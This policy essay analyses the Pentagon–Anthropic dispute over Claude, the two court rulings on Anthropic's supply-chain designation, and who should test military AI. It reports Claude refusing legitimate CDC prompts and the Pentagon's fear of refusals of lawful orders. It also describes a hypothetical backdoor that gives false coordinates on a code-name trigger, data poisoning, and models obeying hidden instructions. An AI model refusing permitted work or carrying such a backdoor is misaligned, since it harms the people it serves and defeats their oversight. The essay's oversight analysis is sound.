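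Michael gave reporters only users' impressions. He said people who worked with Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Speed and ease of use matter in a headquarters, but users can also like a model that states wrong answers confidently. To compare accuracy, the Pentagon would have to test all three models on the same reports, using questions with known answers.

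Staff also get less out of a model when the network limits what it can do. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems, because on GenAI.mil the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform. The same limits would reduce the damage a faulty or hijacked model could do.

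### Two meanings of "reliable"

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company's concern about surveillance was also partly about performance, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that the limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

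According to Lin, Anthropic supported the claim about weapons with its general knowledge of Claude, and there are no error rates for a weapon. The company gave up a lot of business by insisting on the restriction, which suggests that it believed the claim but doesn't show that the claim was correct. The best support comes from Drinkall's simulated conflicts, in which every general-purpose model he tested chose some civilian targets. That evidence is also indirect, because the models were not part of a real weapon with its own sensors and limits.

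The Pentagon did not try to show that Claude was ready for autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. In his view, the military decides how to use a lawful tool. Even under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Pentagon's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, would have required realistic testing before the department fielded an autonomous weapon that ran on Claude.

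Anthropic feared that Claude would make a mistake in carrying out an order, for example by attacking a bus, while the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse a lawful order or that Anthropic would tamper with it. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

#### The evidence on refusal and tampering

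The government's main example of a refusal came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where Claude refused some prompts from staff in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that Claude's training can interfere with legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for users with different needs.

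The Pentagon could have directly measured how often Claude Gov refused military requests. If its testers had submitted 299 representative requests and Claude Gov had refused none, they could have been 95% confident that it refused fewer than 1% of such requests. The testing that Ramasamy described could have produced a figure like this. Lin found nothing in the government's record about the Pentagon's ability to test Claude before deploying it, or about why such tests would not be enough.

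Tampering is harder to rule out by testing. Suppose a developer trained a model to give false coordinates whenever a rare code name appeared in a prompt. Testers could run thousands of ordinary prompts without triggering this behavior. But OpenAI or xAI could also train a model this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also did not claim to have found anything malicious when it audited the Anthropic technology it already had. Michael feared interference during an operation, but Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a deployed model, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

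The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, a commander would have had good reason to object, since an attack could be over before the company responded. But the call would have been for an exception to a stated limit, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

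#### OpenAI's limits

In July, OpenAI described similar limits in its own contracts, which it said allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how the Pentagon reconciles these limits with its demand for all lawful uses. Amodei had called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though OpenAI had just won the business his company was losing.

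Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions Lin described. A ban on battlefield management would cover a tool like Maven, in which the Pentagon had used Claude.

### The ban and the two court cases

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. At the deadline he chose exclusion, and also ordered every company that did business with the military to stop all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no law allowed him to order the wider ban. In June, Trump told agencies in Memorandum 11 to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against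 its policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases, with different results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
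| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |

Lin ruled that the law at issue covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

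The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but read the 2018 law differently. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear these would block work it considered authorised. The evidence they accepted included the refusals at one agency and Anthropic's alleged claim that a potential operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

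Lin was less impressed by what seems to be the same episode. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, but the record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection.

The courts also gave different accounts of Anthropic's restrictions. Lin described the two restrictions on military use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, while the Washington majority emphasised restrictions inside the model. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic writes some limits into contracts and trains other habits into its models. Neither ruling contains a measurement of how often those habits would stop Claude Gov from doing authorised military work.

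The Washington designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, though other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

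### Who could have judged the evidence

The judges were independent, but they had a different question to answer. Lin had to decide whether the government had followed the law, and the appeals court in Washington had to decide whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Because his fear could be reasonable even if it was wrong, Hegseth could win there without showing that Claude Gov had ever refused a military request.

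The Pentagon's rules for the designation that Lin reviewed call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, who had not been negotiating with Anthropic. But Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. Michael was judging the risk of a supplier while in a dispute with it, and he also oversaw the AI office that had given Anthropic its contract. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors.

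CAISI knew Anthropic's models and had a testing agreement with the company, but during the negotiations Memorandum 25 still excluded military uses from the center's responsibilities. In April, the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher. Some officials felt that the feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. If he had stayed and CAISI had found Claude reliable, the Pentagon could have questioned his impartiality.

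The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who does not report to Michael, was better placed to test Claude. Even after the 2025 staff cuts, the director's office could have tested Maven with Claude and real users, counting how often Claude refused requests, which worried the Pentagon, and how often it made mistakes, which worried Anthropic. The government has not disclosed whether the office ever examined Claude. If it did, its findings were not part of the rationale the government gave Lin.

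## Whether civilian institutes should assess military deployments

During the dispute over Claude, no outside body is known to have measured how often the model made mistakes in military work or refused to do it. CAISI and UK AISI have staff who could help design such a test, but nobody appears to have publicly proposed that either institute approve military systems. Critics who want more independent testing mostly want it to come from research centres, the Pentagon's own test office or Congress.

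A more limited option is for an institute to test a targeting tool and give the results to the commander, who would still decide whether to use it. Many objections to a civilian role are strong only if the institute can also forbid a system's use.

### The case for keeping the institutes out

Military evaluators know things about a deployment that a civilian tester would have to learn. CNAS (2024), a Washington defence research institute, recommends testing military AI with data from conditions as close as possible to real operations. The Army has that data and the officers who will use the tool. Its evaluators also know which mistakes matter. Confusing two kinds of enemy lorry may be harmless, but mistaking an ambulance for an enemy lorry may lead to an unlawful strike.

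This is a good reason to involve the military in every test, but not to make it the only judge. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Patriot had been tested for decades. Crews had learned to trust it because it ran largely automatically, and they had no way to question its sensor data.

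Civilian testers would also start with few suitable tests, though military evaluators have the same shortage. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, defence accounts for only about 2% of AI benchmarks, and most of those concern text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

Another objection is that commanders answer for what their forces do. If an institute certified a tool and the tool then picked the wrong building, the commander could blame the certificate and the institute could blame how the commander used the tool. This is a serious objection to giving an institute the final decision, but it matters less if the institute only reports error rates, because a commander who has seen them is easier to hold responsible. Memorandum 11 makes commanders accountable for civil liberties, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the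 memorandum creates no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce this.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to assess military systems. A report on when a targeting tool fails would show an enemy how to hide from it, so each additional reader adds some risk. Kane and Chaudhry write that getting a security clearance alone takes most of a year. However, CAISI's agreements with developers already support classified testing, and several research centres outside the armed services have cleared staff and secure buildings. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to limit who reads the results than to let only the military run the tests.

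Developers voluntarily give the institutes early access to their models, and might share less with an institute that also assessed weapons. A company that didn't want its models used for targeting might stop sharing them if it feared the institute could pass what it learned to a targeting office. A company seeking military contracts might fear losing a sale over a bad result. Either fear would be reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

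It is unclear how much access the institutes would lose. The NSA already works on both kinds of evaluation, but its cyber benchmarking is too new and too secret to show whether developers have become more guarded. An institute could separate its teams and promise not to pass on misuse results without the developer's consent. That promise would be more convincing if it were written into law, because the next administration could rewrite an agreement.

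The practical objection is that civilian institutes are too small. If CAISI spent all of its $10 million annual allocation on the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, it would have at most about $33,000 for each and nothing left for misuse testing. UK AISI has more money and staff, so this objection is weaker in Britain. An institute in either country could limit itself to the few systems whose errors could kill people, but even a few realistic trials with soldiers would be expensive.

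Some officials want CAISI to have a narrow role for other reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing that the center should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He was not discussing military systems, but an institute focused on standards would probably not run trials in a military headquarters. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would make CAISI permanent, emphasised its model evaluations as a resource for civilian regulators.

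Others want the Pentagon to improve its own testing. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes that the Pentagon name one person accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets, require legal reviews of decision-support systems, and pay for more testing now, before the assessment framework due in 2027 is ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported the law that requires that framework. The Carnegie Endowment wants the Pentagon's testing and oversight "modernized, not eliminated". These changes would help, but the Pentagon would still be assessing its own use of AI.

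### The case for an outside judge

A military service that wants a system has reasons to overlook its faults. Its officers may have promised the system to a commander or tied their careers to the programme. The supplier has even stronger reasons, yet Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, note that the Pentagon also relied on Scale AI, one of its language model suppliers, to develop a framework for testing such models. They compare this with the US aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing oversee parts of its own safety certification, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes.

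A counterargument is that the military has reason to find faults in the systems it buys, because it has to fight with them, and it does sometimes find serious ones. In 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Toh and Ayoub cite a Bloomberg report that Maven's accuracy in identifying a tank fell to 30% in snow. These figures came from the military's own evaluation and are among the most damaging made public about a military AI system. But no newer figures are public, and the Pentagon used Maven heavily in the Iran war.

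Outside testing would also give some protection against cuts within the Pentagon. Since Hegseth halved the staff of the operational test office in 2025, the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said the cut signalled faster adoption without the rigorous processes that had existed since the 1980s.

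However, a civilian institute can be just as vulnerable. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days, and no law specifically protects the center. Even a law may not be enough protection. Congress requires the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce harm to civilians, but its staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025, according to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026). An independent evaluator would need a protected budget and a duty to report, as well as a separate office.

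Another argument for a civilian role is that civilians and the military use the same models. If CAISI finds that a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the Pentagon would waste effort by repeating the test. Outside researchers can also test commercial models against government commitments. Tech Policy Press' *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* reports research in which such models systematically failed to apply international standards on women, peace and security. These findings can guide military testers, but they cover only the model, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators have to examine the whole targeting system.

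The public also has an interest in the results. Toh and Ayoub cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who describes AI inside national security agencies as a "double black box" because outsiders can't see how the model reaches its answers or how the agency uses them. They add the companies' commercial secrets as a third layer. If a government kept a system's error rate secret, the public couldn't tell whether it had good reasons or was hiding an embarrassing result.

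Moving the tests to a civilian institute would not solve this by itself. The institute's results on a targeting tool would also be classified, and CAISI apparently can't currently publish even its unclassified assessments. Toh and Ayoub instead want unclassified summaries of what the systems do and whether the military has adequately tested them. The Pentagon could publish these summaries no matter who ran the tests.

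### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Some critics object to the priorities of misuse testing. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that attention to hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden the present use of AI in surveillance and targeting. They are particularly concerned about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

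In 2023, the Biden administration required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and policymakers debated limits on releasing model weights. Khlaaf and colleagues object that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, and that hardly any existing models reached the threshold. The rule would not cover a much smaller model that a company had adapted to find people in surveillance data.

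Companies train commercial models on ordinary people's personal data, which they scrape from the internet or buy from brokers. An army could use such a model to help work out who someone is and where they might be. Its enemies could do the same, and might also extract some of the data from the model. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore see commercial models as a link between data collected for business and lists of military targets.

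Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models make military systems easier to attack. An adversary could plant misleading material on websites that a developer later uses for training, and the military usually can't trace where all the training data came from. They conclude that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial foundation models.

In 2024, the evidence that such systems were already in use was weaker than the argument suggests. Its main examples of deadly use were Israel's Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy systems, which its proponents acknowledge were not foundation models. For foundation models, they relied largely on companies' proposals and advertising. Events have since strengthened the argument. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran war.

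The surveillance part of the argument has also gained support. Just Security warns that language models would expand what the US government can do with communications, including those of many Americans, that it collects without a warrant under its foreign intelligence programmes. Misuse tests don't cover this kind of harm.

None of this shows that misuse testing is a mistake. The objection to computing thresholds doesn't apply to UK AISI's network attack test, which directly measures what a model can do. Models can now complete that attack, so cyber misuse is less hypothetical than it was in 2024. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the public evidence is still mostly indirect, but a small chance of a very large number of deaths can justify a test. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, says in its summary that these risks are "not most pressing" and that policymakers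 must widen their attention. A government could accept that claim about priorities without closing CAISI.

It is harder to show that attention to one danger caused neglect of the other. The CSIS figures on benchmarks fit that explanation, but *Mind the Gap* doesn't measure how officials divided their time. Governments can evidently work on both dangers, since the month the paper appeared, the Biden administration issued Memorandum 25 and its framework, which covered both misuse and the government's own high-impact uses. EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Memorandum 11 has no comparable framework for protecting rights.

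Part of the argument supports more misuse testing. If a hostile government could use a commercial model to locate soldiers or dissidents, CAISI could measure that the same way it measures help with a cyberattack. If the military built its own separate models, as Khlaaf and colleagues suggest it consider, civilian tests of commercial models would be even less informative about military systems. Their five recommendations do not include a civilian evaluator.

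#### AI Now's later work

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have given weaker meanings to engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", and are deciding how much risk is acceptable when that decision belongs to elected governments. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people.

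A single limit of this kind would be hard to set for targeting, because the law weighs the expected harm of each attack against its military value. It still makes sense to separate testing a tool from deciding whether to allow its use. Testers could report that a tool flags five civilian vehicles in every hundred as targets, and someone who answers to voters could decide whether that is acceptable. This counts against letting either the Pentagon's AI office or CAISI's scientists set the standard.

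Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Kane and Chaudhry, by contrast, want testers to compare tools with human analysts. That comparison is useful for ruling a tool out, as Maven's 2024 score shows, but less useful for approving one. A tool that beat the analysts on average could still make the same mistake about hundreds of buildings in one night, which a group of analysts would be unlikely to do.

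AI Now's 2026 report with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, looks at whole targeting systems. Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that such a system links several algorithms, each with its own flaws, and that they feed into one another. For example, if a target passed through five programs that were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all five would be right only about 77% of the time. That is a strong reason to test the complete system, but it doesn't show who should run the test.

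### Designs between separation and civilian approval

Several arrangements would bring in outsiders without giving them the final decision.

| Design | Independence | Access to secrets | Expertise | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres test systems | Outside the service, but often dependent on Pentagon money | Good | Strong on both AI and defence | Kane and Chaudhry; the Federation of American Scientists for cyber benchmarks only |
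| Civilian institutes lend cleared staff | Separate employer, but the host controls their work | Whatever the host allows | Strong on AI, weaker on operations | Apparently nobody |
| Civilian and military testers share methods | None for the final judgement | Little needed | Combines both | The White House, in its 2025 AI Action Plan |
| Inspectors general investigate | Separate from the programme, but inside the department | Good | Mainly auditing and investigation | Already exist |
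| The Pentagon reports to Congress | Readers are outside the executive branch | Depends on what the Pentagon discloses | Limited | Toh and Ayoub; several members of Congress |
| A civilian institute approves systems | High on paper, but vulnerable to political pressure | Would need new powers | Strong on AI, weaker on operations | Apparently nobody |

#### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Pentagon name independent assessors for the classified cyber benchmarking under Executive Order 14409. The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres, which are organisations outside government that do long-term work for it. The Federation wanted a check on the NSA, whose director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering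 Institute and a centre run by the non-profit company MITRE. They have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

Extending the proposal to military deployments would require much more than new tests. A centre can use its own laboratory to run the same cyber tests on every model. To assess a targeting tool, it would need the data, software and officers of the headquarters using it, and it would have to repeat the assessment when any of these changed significantly. Someone would also have to decide beforehand how many errors were acceptable for each use.

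The centres would also be less independent. Their money comes from the Pentagon, which helps when they assess a company's model, but the Pentagon has a stake in the result when they assess a system it wants to use. A centre might even have helped design the system. To stay independent, a centre would need funding that the programme couldn't withdraw, a ban on assessing its own work, and a right to send its findings outside the Pentagon.

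Kane and Chaudhry's proposal comes closest to this. They want Congress to fund independent testing of military AI in universities and federally funded centres, place part of the work outside the Pentagon, and require reports on the results. The testers would use classified operational data, attack each new version of a model, and measure how carefully operators check the model's output at the speed of a real campaign.

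The main difficulty is time, because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release. A centre with a standing set of tests could compare a new model with the old one in that time, but it probably couldn't also run a realistic exercise at every headquarters. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approvals but still require a separate test of whether the system works. Targeting tools would then keep using the older model until the new one passed.

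*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, also from the Federation, proposes a centre sponsored by the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and develop benchmarks. Commerce funding would make the centre more independent of the Pentagon, but the Federation designed it for the Commerce Department's responsibilities, and assessing military systems would add a lot to its work.

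#### Lending people and sharing methods

CAISI or UK AISI could lend cleared specialists to a military test team. The nearest existing arrangement, according to Small Wars Journal, places Anthropic engineers at the NSA to help evaluate and protect commercial models. Memorandum 11 also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government. One advantage of institute staff is that they have no product to sell. But the military team would decide what they saw and whether to act on their advice, and CAISI has few people to spare. Britain could try this more easily, since UK AISI is larger and already works with the defence laboratory Dstl.

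Sharing test methods would cost less than assessing military deployments directly and would expose fewer secrets. For example, CAISI could publish a procedure for planting hidden instructions in documents, and an intelligence agency could apply it to its own messages without telling CAISI the result. The AI Action Plan already supports such cooperation. The Pentagon would benefit from shared methods. It lacks standardised, comprehensive AI safety benchmarks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. But a military service using a shared method could still accept a system that scored badly.

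#### Inspectors general and auditors

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates the department from within and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), an inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm, that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on such harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

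These findings are important, but they concern how the department is organised, and most came after the damage was done. An inspector general would have to hire testers or examine someone else's results to learn whether a tool confuses ambulances with lorries. So would the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is more independent because it works for Congress. Its October review exposed the vacancies in the Pentagon's responsible AI office, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, but did not establish how well any targeting system performs. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to ask the GAO for a wider review of how the Pentagon protects privacy and civil rights when it uses AI.

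#### Reports to legislators

Two proposed Senate bills would require the Pentagon to report on or document its work. Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act would require annual risk assessments. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require records of how the Pentagon selected targets, so that investigators could review an attack afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Those records could help show whether a mistake came from a tool or an officer, if the tool logged what it recommended and why.

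A bipartisan bill from September 2026 would create a narrow reporting duty. Large AI suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon about acute national security risks within 72 hours, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill concentrates on espionage, theft and tampering, so even thousands of targeting errors by a model that no one had tampered with would not clearly trigger a report.

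Congress would also need people who could understand the reports. It abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and Toh and Ayoub propose a new group of science and technology experts to advise members. With their help, a committee could ask how many trials the Pentagon ran, under what conditions, and with which version of the model. The Pentagon would then find it harder to give only a vague assurance of "rigorous testing".

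In Britain, the government could send similar reports to Parliament. The Intelligence and Security Committee can examine classified evidence about the intelligence agencies, but the Defence Committee, which oversees most of the armed forces' work, depends largely on what the Ministry of Defence agrees to share. A useful first report could list the AI systems that help select targets and who tested each one, with error rates in a classified annex.
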